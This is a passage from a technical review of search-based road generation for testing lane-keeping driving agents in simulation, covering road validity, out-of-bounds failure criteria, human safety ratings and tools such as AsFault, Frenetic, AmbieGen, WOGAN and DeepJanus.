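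An invalid road does not count as a failure of the driving agent, because the agent never drives it. Tools try to avoid such roads in different ways. AmbieGen gives them a fitness of zero, OptAngle makes validity one of its search objectives, and *AdaFrenetic at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (2022) describes a version of Frenetic that adjusts the road points to produce fewer invalid roads. The table gives the share of valid roads for tools whose encoding the reports describe, or a range where the share differed between a competition's two set-ups.

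| Tool and year | Encoding | Valid roads |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper, 2021 | Catmull-Rom control points | 90% |
| GA-Bézier, 2021 (two versions) | Bézier control points | 89–93% |
| Frenetic, 2021 | Curvature | 72–74% |
| Swat, 2021 | Typed segments | 96% |
| AmbieGen, 2022 | Typed segments | 97% |
| CRAG, 2023 | Segment lengths and curvatures | 96% |
| WOGAN, 2023 | Curvature | 53–54% |
| EvoMBT, 2023 | Paths through a state-machine model | 100% |
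| OptAngle, 2024 | Relative angles | 98–99.8% |
| AmbieGenVAE, 2024 | Latent space | 96–97% |

The share of generated roads that are valid does not depend on the encoding alone. CRAG and WOGAN both work with curvature, but one produced 96% valid roads and the other little more than half. Blattner and colleagues report that about 50% of Frenetic's roads were valid, but the counts that Panichella and colleagues published give 72% and 74%.

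Overly sharp turns were the main cause of rejection in 2021. They appeared in most of Frenetic's invalid roads and in all 581 invalid roads that GA-Bézier produced in 30 runs. Deeper never produced a road that crossed itself or left the map, so its invalid roads must also have been too sharp. This would be expected, because a search for difficult roads keeps moving towards tighter bends until it reaches the limit. A learned encoding has the same problem. VAE training penalises a copy of a road for being inaccurate but not for being invalid, and Humeniuk and Khomh show a valid road that the decoder reconstructed with a slightly too sharp turn.

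Invalid roads waste little of a tool's time because rejecting one is much faster than running a simulation, which takes 30 to 60 seconds according to Humeniuk and Khomh. Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023) write in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* that invalid roads reduced WOGAN's effectiveness. But WOGAN generated an average of 735.5 roads per run against BeamNG.AI, of which about 399 were valid. Spirale came next with about 341 valid roads, and EvoMBT, whose roads were all valid, had 295. The share of valid roads would matter more if the checks were slow or if a tool had a fixed number of attempts.

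### Valid roads and road-design rules

A valid road can still be one that no engineer would build for the speed of the test. In the United States, engineers commonly follow the design guide of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which calculates the minimum radius R of a bend in metres as:

R = V² / (127 · (e + f))

In AASHTO's formula for the minimum curve radius, V is the design speed in km/h, e is the sideways slope of the road surface, and f is the maximum sideways tyre friction allowed, as a fraction of the car's weight. AASHTO sets f for driver comfort, well below the grip of dry tyres. At 15 mph (24 km/h), f is 0.32, which gives a minimum radius of 14.3 metres (47 feet) on a road without banking. The reciprocal of this radius matches frenetic-lib's curvature limit of 0.0698 almost exactly, so the limit probably comes from the 15 mph rule.

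At 70 km/h, the speed limit for BeamNG.AI in the competitions, f falls to 0.15 and the minimum radius on a flat road rises to about 257 metres. A right-angle bend of that radius needs a square at least 257 metres wide, which does not fit on the map. The longest arc that fits runs between opposite corners and turns through about 67 degrees. Banking the road by 6% would reduce the minimum radius to 184 metres, so a right-angle bend would fit, but the competition roads are flat. On this map, a generator that followed the rule for 70 km/h could produce little more than one gentle bend per road.

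The two usual agents, DAVE-2 and BeamNG.AI, therefore face different tests on the same road. DAVE-2 drove at up to 25 km/h in 2023 and 2024. At that speed, a bend with a radius of 14.3 metres requires a friction coefficient of 0.34, barely more than the design rule allows. At 70 km/h it would require 2.7, but ordinary tyres on a dry road provide about 1, so BeamNG.AI would have to slow to roughly 43 km/h to get round the bend.

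Such a bend can still be a fair test. Real roads have bends tighter than the speed limit suggests, and competent drivers slow down for them. BeamNG.AI can do the same because it knows the road in advance. A failure there shows that the agent planned its speed or path badly, but not that it would leave its lane on a road built for 70 km/h.

### Flat, empty roads in sunshine

All the competition roads are flat, empty and sunny. This makes it easier to attribute a failure to the road's shape, but it excludes many conditions that affect steering. A crest can hide the next bend from DAVE-2's camera, and low sun or worn markings can make the lane hard to see. Light doesn't affect BeamNG.AI, but grip does. If rain halved the grip, the highest possible speed on the bend with a 14.3-metre radius would fall from about 43 to 30 km/h.

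Slope is the easiest of these to add to the existing tools, since each road point only needs a height. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Udine, Fabris added elevation to the test roads, and some outcomes changed. A result from a flat road therefore may not hold for a hilly road with the same outline.

Other work makes the layout more realistic. In a Delft thesis, Roseboom (2022) extracted existing roads, converted them into test roads and mutated them by adding, moving or removing points. Starting from real roads makes implausible shapes less likely, although repeated mutation can still produce them. *RoadGen* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) connects eight types of adjustable road component into larger layouts, because earlier generators produced either isolated components or complete networks of simple ones.

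Weather and lighting have received less attention in this line of tools. In 2022, Humeniuk and colleagues planned to add weather and obstacles to AmbieGen. The 2025 RILaST paper includes weather and lighting in its formal definition of a test, but its road experiments all use a sunny day.

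## Deciding whether a drive has failed

After the car has driven a valid road, the tester needs a test oracle, which is a rule for deciding from the log whether the drive passed or failed. Road-generation studies commonly use one of two oracles, both based on how far the car strays from its lane.

### Lane margin and OOB tolerance

Under the first rule, a drive fails if its smallest lane margin is negative:

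min (w/2 − d) < 0

As before, w is the lane width and d is the car's distance from the lane centre. The drive fails when d exceeds w/2, by which point half of the car is over the line. In a lane four metres wide, that threshold is two metres.

The second rule looks at the share of the car's area that lies outside the lane, and a drive fails when this share exceeds the OOB tolerance. For a car of width c that is parallel to the lane, the share outside is (d + c/2 − w/2) / c. Setting it equal to the tolerance τ gives the distance at which the drive fails:

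d = w/2 + c · (τ − 1/2)

For a car two metres wide in a four-metre lane, the results are:

| OOB tolerance | Distance from lane centre at failure | Lane margin at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 0.5 | 2.0 m | 0 m |
| 0.85 | 2.7 m | −0.7 m |
| 0.95 | 2.9 m | −0.9 m |

The two rules agree at a tolerance of 0.5. On a straight road they agree even if the car is at an angle, because any line through the centre of a rectangle cuts it in half. At other tolerances the angle affects the result. A car 4.5 metres long and turned 30 degrees towards the line reaches a tolerance of 0.1 at about 0.9 metres from the lane centre and 0.85 at about 2.9 metres.

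The lane margin also measures how close a passing drive came to failing, so it can serve as a fitness function. Under an OOB tolerance of 0.85, a car that strays 0.2 metres gets the same verdict as one that strays 2.6 metres.

### How the rule moves the edge of failure

Suppose a tester sharpens one bend step by step and measures how far the same car strays on each version. The distances below are invented, and the car stays parallel to the lane.

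| Bend radius | Greatest distance from lane centre | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.5, or lane margin | Tolerance 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.9 m | pass | pass | pass |
| 35 m | 1.4 m | fail | pass | pass |
| 30 m | 1.9 m | fail | pass | pass |
| 25 m | 2.4 m | fail | fail | pass |
| 20 m | 2.9 m | fail | fail | fail |

For the same agent and roads, failure begins between 40 and 35 metres under the strictest rule and between 25 and 20 metres under the most lenient. A study that describes where an agent starts to fail therefore has to state its criterion, and boundaries found under different criteria aren't directly comparable.

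The rule can also change which of two agents looks better. Suppose one agent strays 1.3 metres on each of ten roads, while another strays 0.5 metres on nine of them and three metres on the tenth. Raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.85 reduces the first agent's failures from ten to none, while the second agent fails once at either setting. Such reversals are also a problem in practice. In *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020) rewrote three types of existing oracle in a common language, applied them to the same driving systems, and got significantly different rankings.

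### Settings in the tool competitions

The organisers of the yearly tool competitions chose these tolerances:

| Year | Agent | Speed limit | OOB tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, long runs | BeamNG.AI | none | 0.95 |
| 2021, short runs | BeamNG.AI | 70 km/h | 0.85 |
| 2022 | BeamNG.AI | 70 km/h | 0.85 |
| 2022 | DAVE-2 | 35 km/h | 0.1 |
| 2023 | BeamNG.AI | 70 km/h | 0.85 |
| 2023 | DAVE-2 | 25 km/h | 0.1 |

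According to Gambi and colleagues, the stricter tolerance for DAVE-2 compensates for its lower speed, because a slower car is harder to push out of its lane. Even so, the tools in 2023 found fewer failures of DAVE-2 than of BeamNG.AI.

These settings are a sensible way to give every tool some failures to find, but they make "failure" mean different things for the two agents. With the example car, DAVE-2 fails once 20 centimetres of its width are over the line, while BeamNG.AI can drive with 1.6 metres of its width in the oncoming lane and still pass. The settings would be the wrong way round as a measure of danger, because the looser limit applies to the faster car, and a car at 70 km/h has almost eight times the kinetic energy it has at 25 km/h.

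Researchers can partly fix this afterwards by applying a different tolerance to the logged drives. If the log contains the car's position and heading, they can apply a stricter tolerance without rerunning the simulations. Applying a more lenient tolerance is a problem if the simulation stopped at the first failure, because the log doesn't show whether the car would have gone further out or come back.

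### Poor driving inside the lane

A car can weave, brake erratically or stay close to the line for a whole drive without failing under either rule. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) looked for measures that would detect such driving. They drew on research on human drivers, such as studies of people who are tired or on the phone, and extracted 126 measures from 281 papers. Of these, 26 suited a single car in the Udacity simulator, which is simple and has fixed tracks.

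They then had 63 people rate clips of DAVE-2 driving on three tracks, from 1 (very low quality) to 5 (excellent). Each clip lasted 10 to 15 seconds and showed either a well-trained network or a mutant, a copy that the researchers had deliberately damaged. They discarded two questionnaires because the raters agreed too little, which left scores for 96 clips.

| Measure | Correlation with human score |
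|---|---|
| Mean distance from lane centre | −0.64 |
| Number of line crossings | −0.54 |
| Greatest distance from lane centre | −0.47 |
| Number of crashes | −0.46 |
| Variation in braking | −0.34 |

The average distance from the lane centre matched people's judgement best. The greatest distance, which reflects the worst moment of the drive as the usual failure criteria do, matched it less well. Raters agreed with each other only to a "fair" degree on most questionnaires, which limits how closely any measure could match their judgement. The best measure also varied with the track, and on a hilly one with narrow curves it was the variation in braking.

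To build an oracle, Jahangirova and colleagues combined several measures and gave each a threshold. A stretch of road passes only if every measure stays within its threshold:

m₁ ≤ t₁ and m₂ ≤ t₂ and … and mₙ ≤ tₙ

The simplest threshold is the worst value that the good network reaches anywhere on the track, which guarantees no false alarms for that network. In the team's example, the good network scores 0.5 on a measure in one stretch and 0.4 in another, so the threshold is 0.5. A mutant that scores 1.5 in either stretch triggers an alarm. Accepting a few false alarms allows tighter thresholds. The team used a constraint solver to find the thresholds that catch the most bad driving for a given number of false alarms.

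They set the thresholds with DAVE-2 and tested them on Chauffeur. They excluded mutants that crashed or crossed a line, since an ordinary oracle would catch them, leaving 33 mutants of Chauffeur. The percentages in the paper imply that the track had 28 stretches.

| Measures combined | False alarms allowed on DAVE-2 | Stretches with a false alarm on undamaged Chauffeur | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
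| 1 | 0 | 0 of 28 | 1 of 33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 of 28 | 16 of 33 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 28 | 33 of 33 |
| 7 | 0 | 11 of 28 | 33 of 33 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 of 28 | 24 of 33 |

The paper's main result is that two measures, variation in braking and greatest distance from the lane centre, catch every mutant with 7% false alarms. But a mutant counts as caught if it triggers one alarm anywhere on the track, and the original Chauffeur network triggers two, so the same standard would reject it too. The result with seven measures and no false alarms is stronger because it separates 24 of the 33 mutants from the original, and a test for line crossings would have missed all 24.

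Such an oracle is hard to transfer to generated roads. The thresholds come from one track with gentle bends, and a network has to steer and brake far more to take a hairpin correctly. The number of false alarms on Chauffeur also rose and fell unpredictably as the team changed the settings, so a tester could not have picked the best settings in advance. The measures have other uses. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) counts failures by negative fitness but also records the greatest distance from the lane centre as a measure of driving quality. *XMutant* (2025) compares that distance, and the amount of steering, before and after each change to a road, so it can detect worse driving even when the car stays in its lane.

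### How people judge passes and failures

Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, tested the OOB criterion against people's sense of safety. They recruited 50 participants, 37 of them from computer science, and showed them drives in BeamNG.tech and CARLA on roads from Frenetic. Each participant watched on an ordinary screen, then through a virtual-reality headset, first from outside the car and then from the driver's seat. In each view they saw a warm-up drive, a drive without obstacles and a drive with obstacles such as speed bumps and bollards. They rated the last two from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In some additional CARLA drives, they could control the speed with a keyboard but not the steering.

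People rated passing drives as safer than failing ones, so the criterion measures something they care about. The effect was moderate. A randomly chosen passing drive has a higher safety rating than a randomly chosen failing one about 66% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no relation.

Obstacles changed the ratings of failing drives even more. The OOB criterion treats failing drives the same with or without obstacles, but people rated a failing drive without obstacles safer than one with obstacles 71% of the time. For passing drives, obstacles made no significant difference. The comments suggest that leaving the road seemed less dangerous when there was nothing to hit. Several people complained that the car had hit an obstacle, while one who had watched it drive onto the grass called this unsafe but not very unsafe, since nothing there posed a threat.

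Participants also felt safer when they controlled the speed, but the headset made no significant difference. The statistical tests treat the ratings as independent, although each person gave about a dozen ratings for the drives without speed control, so the very small p-values overstate the certainty. The study also used only a few roads, and participants judged how safe a drive looked, which may differ from how likely it was to cause harm.

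### Lane departure as a measure of danger

Birchler and colleagues argue that the OOB criterion misses obvious dangers. In one of their examples, a car passes because it stays in its lane, even though it ignores a speed bump at 50 km/h and heads towards solid posts. In another, it passes despite running a red light. The criterion can also be too strict, since putting two wheels on flat grass beside an empty road may harm nobody. It also treats both sides of the lane the same, although on a real road one side may lead to a verge and the other to oncoming traffic.

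The argument for keeping this criterion is that it needs only the car's position, heading and size, and produces the same result whoever applies it. People cannot rate every road in a search that tests hundreds, and the raters in the Udacity study often disagreed. The criterion also suits the empty competition roads, where most of the dangers it misses cannot occur. Collision rate, which 26 of the studies surveyed in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) use as a safety measure, would be useless on a road with nothing to hit. Collision rate is not enough on busier roads either. Connected Places Catapult's *Implementing and evaluating safety metrics for CAVs*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, calls collisions and time-to-collision inadequate when used by themselves.

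Lane departure is therefore a reasonable test of lane keeping on an empty road but a weak test of safety in general. Even on an empty road, it misses a car that stops inside its lane, and Panichella and colleagues list stopping in the middle of the road among the problems that a generated road should expose. The verdict is also only as objective as the chosen tolerance, and nobody has derived 0.1 or 0.85 from the harm that a departure would cause.

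### Other failure criteria

Some newer criteria keep the focus on the lane but measure the departure differently. *VLM-CASE* (2026) subtracts half the car's width from the lane margin:

clearance = (w − c)/2 − d

This value turns negative as soon as the car's side crosses the line, which happens at one metre from the lane centre in the earlier example. For a car parallel to the lane, this corresponds to an OOB tolerance of zero. Industrial tools offer similar choices. In Foretellix's *Narrow Oncoming Ego Lateral Incursion evaluation scenario*, the tester sets the share of the car's width that must be in the oncoming lane, which is zero by default. Foretellix's *off road checker* has separate thresholds for warnings and errors. By default, it warns at 10 centimetres off the road outside junctions.

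Birchler and colleagues criticise the OOB criterion for judging a single instant and suggest a time window instead. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) describes such a criterion, under which a drive fails if the car stays more than 0.5 metres from the centreline for two seconds outside intersections. If the simulator updates ten times a second, that means 20 updates in a row, and the count resets when the car comes back within the limit. The rule catches a car that persistently drives off-centre, even if all its wheels are in the lane. However, a car that swings 1.5 metres out for one second passes, so the rule needs a separate check of the car's outline. The paper includes one that tests whether the car stays on the drivable area.

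Other work tries to detect loss of control itself. *DriveFuzz* (2022) compares the car's steering, speed and sideways acceleration to recognise understeer, when the car turns less than its wheels should make it, and oversteer, when the rear swings out. In one simulated drive, a car slides on a puddle while turning left. The software first reports understeer at frame 177, and at frame 220 the car is about to mount the pavement. On generated roads, such a signal could help distinguish a bend taken too fast from one the network misread.

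A tester can also combine several criteria. *SafePlanner* (2026) adds up weighted scores for the distance to other vehicles, the average distance from the lane centre and the average angle between the car and the lane. This gives the search a single number to work with, but someone has to choose the weights, and a good score on one part can hide a bad one on another. *scenoRITA* (2021) keeps its five oracles separate, so an engineer can see what went wrong. The oracles come from the developers of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and range from collisions to passenger comfort.

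## Searching for roads that make the car leave the lane

Many test generators aim only to find roads on which the driving agent fails. Most propose roads, score each one and use the scores to propose harder roads. Some get every score from a full drive in the simulator. Others estimate the scores with a simple formula or a trained network and simulate only the most promising roads.

### AsFault

*Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (Gambi, Müller and Fraser, 2019) presented AsFault, a genetic algorithm that simulates every candidate road. The method began as a master's thesis, *Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Müller, 2018). Müller started with 25 random roads on a map two kilometres square and let BeamNG.AI drive each one. The program recorded the car's rear-axle position every quarter of a second. A road's fitness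 was the greatest distance between that position and the lane centre. Müller preferred this to counting lane departures, because the count could be zero for every early road.

Crossover cuts two roads at a random joint in each and swaps the ends, which can create a difficulty that neither parent had. For example, if one road starts with a long straight and another has a hairpin after a short straight, the swap can put the hairpin after the long straight, where the car arrives at a higher speed. Mutation replaces one segment with a random one. If the new pieces cross each other or leave the map, the algorithm tries again, but it becomes more likely to give up with each attempt. It always keeps the best road for the next generation.

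Müller compared 50 generations of 25 roads with 50 random sets of 25 roads, and kept the random set that caused the most out-of-bounds episodes. An out-of-bounds episode is an unbroken period in which the centre of the rear axle is outside the lane. The diversity of a set is the share of all possible pairs of neighbouring segment shapes that appear in its 25 roads.

| BeamNG.AI setting | Episodes, evolved roads | Episodes, best random set | Diversity, evolved | Diversity, random |
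|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47.0 | 28.4 | 0.13% | 0.30% |
| Reckless | 44.3 | 25.0 | 0.14% | 0.30% |

These are averages over seven runs, and all the differences between evolved and random roads are significant. The 2019 paper reports a similar advantage, with up to twice as many lane departures as random testing.

The random baseline is weaker than it looks, because evolution could keep the best individual roads while the random method had to keep or discard 25 at a time. If episodes occur independently and at the same rate on every random road, a best set with 28 episodes implies about 0.75 per road. By a rough calculation, the best 25 of all 1,250 random roads would then have about 85 episodes, well above 47. Evolution would also gain from choosing among all the roads it had driven, so the experiment doesn't show which method finds more failures in the same number of drives. It does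 show that evolution can concentrate many failures in a few roads.

This search gets stuck as successful pieces of road spread through the population and the variety of segment pairs falls from one generation to the next. In later runs with networks of connected roads, the number of episodes rose quickly for about 15 generations and slowly after that. Müller tried multiplying each test's fitness by its average difference from the other tests, and then also raised the mutation rate from 50% to 100%. Neither change increased diversity significantly. Müller attributes this to the large number of possible segment pairs, which made this uniqueness score nearly the same for every test, so a slightly larger distance from the lane centre outweighed it.

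The other problem is time. A run took 34.2 hours on average, 33.1 of them in the simulator. Shorter tests on a map with a quarter of the area cut the run time to a little over half, and the evolved road networks still caused three quarters as many episodes. Later tools had much less time. According to *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024), one drive in the tool competition's set-up takes 30 to 40 seconds, so two hours allow at most 180 to 240 drives, which is fewer than ten generations of 25 roads.

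Deeper and GA-Bézier also score roads by simulating them. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* describes versions of Deeper that use a genetic algorithm or one of two evolution strategies. In the (μ+λ) strategy, μ parents compete with their λ offspring for places in the next generation. This preserves the best road, but its descendants may take over the population. The (μ,λ) strategy discards all parents, which makes it easier to escape a local optimum but can lose good roads. For GA-Bézier, *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (2021) reports at least one failing road in every trial of every configuration. Random generation might also have found failing roads in every trial, so this result doesn't show that evolution was necessary.

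### Frenetic

*Frenetic algorithm excels at SBST Competition!*, an announcement of the tool's 2021 results, describes Frenetic as a genetic search over road curvatures, with additions that make the roads more diverse. Frenetic starts with random roads and simulates every valid candidate. Its only fitness function measures how close the car came to leaving its lane, or how far it went beyond it. If a promising test passes, the tool changes some of the road's curvatures to make it harder.

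When a road fails, Frenetic transforms the whole road, for example by mirroring it or reversing the order of its bends, and then stops using the original as a parent. The new road keeps the difficult curvatures but is a different test. Even mirroring changes the test, because the car drives in the right-hand lane, which is on the inside of a right turn and the outside of a left turn. This diversity rule keeps the search from repeatedly making near-copies of a failing road, but the search can still produce the same kind of bend in other ways.

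Blattner and colleagues object to using distance from the lane centre as the fitness function. Good drivers move towards the outside of the lane before a bend to make their path less sharp, so a large distance can be a sign of correct driving. This is a realistic concern for BeamNG.AI because, as Müller notes, its "aggression" setting controls how much of the road its planned line may use. A search that rewards distance can therefore use up drives on roads where the agent is only taking a wide line.

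Their own tool, Frenilla, scores roads using a prediction instead of the distance. They trained a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences, on 12,561 stretches of road from earlier simulations. The network estimates the probability that the car will be out of bounds at each point on a new road, and the sum of these probabilities is the road's fitness. A genetic algorithm can then evolve roads for 50 generations without running the simulator. On validation data, the network identified 52% of the out-of-bounds points and correctly classified 96% of the others as in bounds.

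Frenilla produced about 509 failures in two hours of simulation, compared with 20 to 25 for Frenetic in the 2021 competition. Most of that difference probably has little to do with the search. Blattner and colleagues took Frenetic's figure from the competition report, where a drive failed only if more than 85% of the car was outside the lane, but they set the limit for Frenilla at 30%. Frenilla's drives also lasted only about nine seconds each, so far more fitted into the two hours. The average distance between a generated road and its nearest training example was below the threshold at which the tool treats two roads as duplicates, so the search was partly rediscovering roads already known to cause failures.

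### AmbieGen

AmbieGen avoids most simulation by using a simple car model, which Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems*, set out in full. The model car moves at speed v in direction θ, and d is its signed distance from the road's centre line. If d stays within a small limit e, the car goes straight and speeds up. Beyond the limit it turns back and slows down:

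change in θ per second = −arctan(k/v) if d > e, +arctan(k/v) if d < −e, otherwise 0

change in v per second = −α if d is beyond the limit, otherwise +β

The team tuned the constants to match paths recorded in BeamNG, which gave k = 3.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and a starting speed of 7. If speeds are in metres per second, the model car can turn with a radius of about 15 metres at its starting speed but needs a radius of about 30 metres at a speed of 10. Sharp bends after long straights are therefore especially hard for it.

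The search has five steps:

1. Generate a population of random roads.
2. Let the model car follow each road, and record its greatest distance from the centre line as the first objective.
3. Compare each road's segments with those of a reference road, such as the one with the best first score, and use the difference as the second objective.
4. Evolve the population with NSGA-II.
5. Send the roads on the final Pareto front, about seven on average, to the simulator, and start again with a new random population.

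Scoring 100,000 roads with the car model took 23 minutes, or about 14 milliseconds per road. A drive in BeamNG takes more than 2,000 times as long. But the model is crude. After tuning, the average Hausdorff distance between its path and the car's path in the simulator was 13.7. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. Some of the gap may come from recordings that stopped when the simulated car left the lane. The model can still be useful if roads that are hard for it are also hard for the system being tested.

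Adding the second objective increased diversity without a significant loss in the first objective. But the team compared the ten best roads from a single-objective search with a Pareto front, which NSGA-II is designed to spread out. The diversity objective also compares each road with only one reference road, so two roads can both differ from it and still resemble each other.

Humeniuk and colleagues restart the search to escape local optima, which are populations where every small change makes the roads easier for the model. Restarting can't correct the model itself, and because the search never uses the simulator's results, AmbieGen can keep proposing a type of bend that BeamNG.AI handles well. The model also has no camera, so it can't predict failures caused by DAVE-2 misreading an image.

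### WOGAN

WOGAN learns its substitute for the simulator during testing. In *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems* (2022), a road consists of five curvatures, each applied over 15 metres. The road's fitness is the largest share of the car that was outside the lane at any moment.

WOGAN first simulates the car on a set of random roads. It then trains one network, the analyser, to predict a road's fitness from its curvatures, and another, the generator, to turn random numbers into roads that resemble those with high fitness. The generator is part of a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, in which a third network estimates how far the generated roads are, as a group, from the high-fitness examples. WOGAN then generates candidate roads, picks one with high predicted fitness, simulates the car on it and adds the result to the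 training data. As the run continues, WOGAN trains the generator on increasingly difficult roads.

WOGAN only has to simulate the roads it chooses, and unlike AmbieGen, it can correct its predictions when a drive turns out differently. It is weakest at the start, because the networks learn nothing useful if the first random roads cause no difficulty. The fitness function makes this more likely because it is zero as long as the whole car stays inside the lane. Later, the generator may end up producing only one type of failing road because it learns from its own earlier successes.

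### RIGAA

RIGAA, built by the team behind AmbieGen, uses reinforcement learning to give a genetic algorithm a better starting population. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. RIGAA's agent builds a road one segment at a time, and its reward comes from an estimate of the road's difficulty that takes little compute. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) describes how the trained agent then guides the creation of the initial population, from which the genetic algorithm continues the search.

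*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that RIGAA found more vehicle failures than AmbieGen and converged faster. Since both tools use evolution, this comparison is mainly evidence for starting the search from better roads. Roseboom found something similar without reinforcement learning. A genetic search that used real roads found more failures than one that used random roads.

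If the agent has learned only a few ways to build a difficult road, its roads will resemble each other and crossover will produce little variety. Mixing in random roads reduces this problem. The agent also needs training before the first test, so a fair comparison has to include that time or spread it over many test runs.

### CRAG and EvoMBT

CRAG starts by covering combinations of road features instead of looking for the hardest road. It limits segment lengths and curvatures to a few values and uses combinatorial testing to choose which ones to combine. For example, if a road has four segments that each turn left, go straight or turn right, there are 81 possible roads, but nine well-chosen ones cover every combination of directions for every pair of segments. A local search then adjusts the exact lengths and curvatures.

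CRAG chooses the combinations without simulation, then runs the resulting roads in the simulator. According to Biagiola and colleagues, it found the most varied failures of any competing tool in 2023 for both agents, which fits its broad initial set of roads. The method can miss a failure that requires three particular segments in a row, because covering every pair doesn't guarantee that any road contains all three. Covering triples would find it but requires more roads.

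EvoMBT searches a state machine that models the permitted roads. Each transition adds a piece of road if certain conditions hold. An evolutionary algorithm looks for paths that together cover the transitions, and the tool turns each path into a road. EvoMBT generates all the roads before the first drive and uses the simulator only to check whether the car passes. The search can reach full coverage without finding a difficult road, and nothing then directs it towards one. The model's conditions help keep the roads valid, but a badly chosen set of states can exclude roads on which the car would fail.

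### Guided search against random sampling

The usual argument for all these methods is that they find more failures than random sampling with the same amount of simulation. In one of the more direct comparisons, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol gave each method two hours to generate roads and test BeamNG.AI on them, and repeated this 30 times. The last column of the table below is the average number of failures divided by the average number of valid roads.

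| Method | Roads proposed | Valid roads | Failures | Failures per valid road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 150 | 138 | 14 | 10% |
| Frenetic | 190 | 136 | 14 | 10% |
| Random search | 87 | 65 | 8 | 12% |

AmbieGen and Frenetic found significantly more failures in two hours than random search did. AmbieGen's roads were no more likely to cause a failure than those from random search, but AmbieGen tested twice as many in the simulator. For each road it tested, random search generated about 5,090 random roads, scored them with the car model and sent only the best one to the simulator. AmbieGen used about the same number of evaluations per search but sent seven roads, so random search spent more of its two hours on the car model.

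For the same number of drives, the two methods performed about equally well. The failure counts are rounded averages, so the small difference in the last column means little. Sending the seven best random roads each time would have allowed more drives, though probably with a lower failure rate. The result suggests that much of AmbieGen's benefit in the simulator comes from the car model, which takes little compute to run. Evolution was clearly better on the model itself. After 100,000 evaluations, the best evolved road pushed the model car almost twice as far from the centre line as the best random one.

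Humeniuk and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm that scored roads in the full simulator, with settings taken from AsFault. It found fewer failures than any of the other three methods, including random search. This is consistent with Müller's result, because Müller's search had 1,250 drives to improve its roads and this one had at most about 240. An evolutionary search that needs a full drive to score each road may be too slow for a two-hour budget. But Frenetic also scores roads by driving them, and it matched AmbieGen, so its rules for reusing failing roads may matter more than selecting fitter parents.

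In Humeniuk and Khomh's 2025 experiments, evolving roads directly as curvature values had no significant advantage over choosing them at random. RILaST's large gains came mainly from its learned encoding and the roads used to train that encoding.

The comparison also depends on how the random roads are generated. *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems* estimates that five random curvatures give a valid road 48% of the time, while six random points on the map do so only 0.36% of the time. WOGAN's curvatures range from −0.07 to 0.07, and half of that range corresponds to bends with a radius below 29 metres. Random roads in this encoding are therefore already difficult, and a search that easily beats random points may not beat random curvatures.

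Guided search has more to gain when failures are rare. If one road in ten fails, 200 random drives find about 20 failures, and even a perfect search could find only ten times as many. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* includes a much harder case with AmbieGen's car model, where the failure threshold is so hard to reach that random search succeeds in fewer than 20% of runs of 300 evaluations. This implies that fewer than one random road in about 1,300 fails. Two hundred random drives would usually find nothing, but a guided search could still learn from near misses. Random sampling therefore tends to look good when a weak driving agent or a strict OOB tolerance makes failures common, and guidance becomes more valuable as the agent improves.

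Near misses help a search only if they lead towards failures. Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that most test methods assume a system that passes a difficult test will also pass easier ones. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested in traffic scenarios did not behave this way. If the same is true of a steering network on generated roads, the network may fail on a moderate bend after passing a sharp one. A search that has already moved on to sharper bends would miss that failure, but random sampling could still find it.

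Li and colleagues also warn that tests designed only to be extreme can put a vehicle in situations it physically cannot handle. Few valid roads are impossible to drive, because the agent can slow down. But a search that rewards distance from the lane centre doesn't distinguish failures that better steering could have prevented from those that only a much lower speed could have prevented. An engineer has to check which kind occurred, for example by repeating the test on the same road with a lower speed limit.

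## Finding pairs of similar roads on either side of failure

When a car leaves its lane on a very sharp bend, an engineer can't tell from that failure whether it would also have failed on a gentler one. DeepJanus, a tool by Riccio and Tonella, searches for the point at which failure begins. It returns pairs of similar roads, called frontier pairs, where the lane-keeping system drives one road correctly and fails on the other. All such pairs together form the system's frontier of behaviours.

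A search for single failing roads can go far past the point where the agent starts to fail, to roads that no driver should have to handle. Riccio and Tonella argue that a failing road is more likely to be a fair test if the agent can handle a very similar one. A good agent's frontier should therefore contain few roads of the kind the agent is meant to handle.

### How DeepJanus scores a pair

DeepJanus starts from 12 seed roads on which the car stays in its lane. It pairs each seed with a mutated copy. Later mutations also change only one road in a pair, by moving a control point by 1 to 6 metres. If the new road is invalid or identical to its partner, the tool tries again. NSGA-II then selects among the pairs using two fitness functions.

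The second function, f₂, moves a pair towards the edge of failure. It uses the smallest lane margin on each road, e₁ and e₂, and the search minimises it:

f₂ = e₁ · e₂ if the product is positive, otherwise −1

The table gives invented values for a lane four metres wide.

| Pair | e₁ | e₂ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roads easy | 1.6 m | 1.5 m | 2.40 |
| One road harder | 1.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.64 |
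| Both roads hard | 0.5 m | 0.4 m | 0.20 |
| One pass, one failure | 0.3 m | −0.2 m | −1 |
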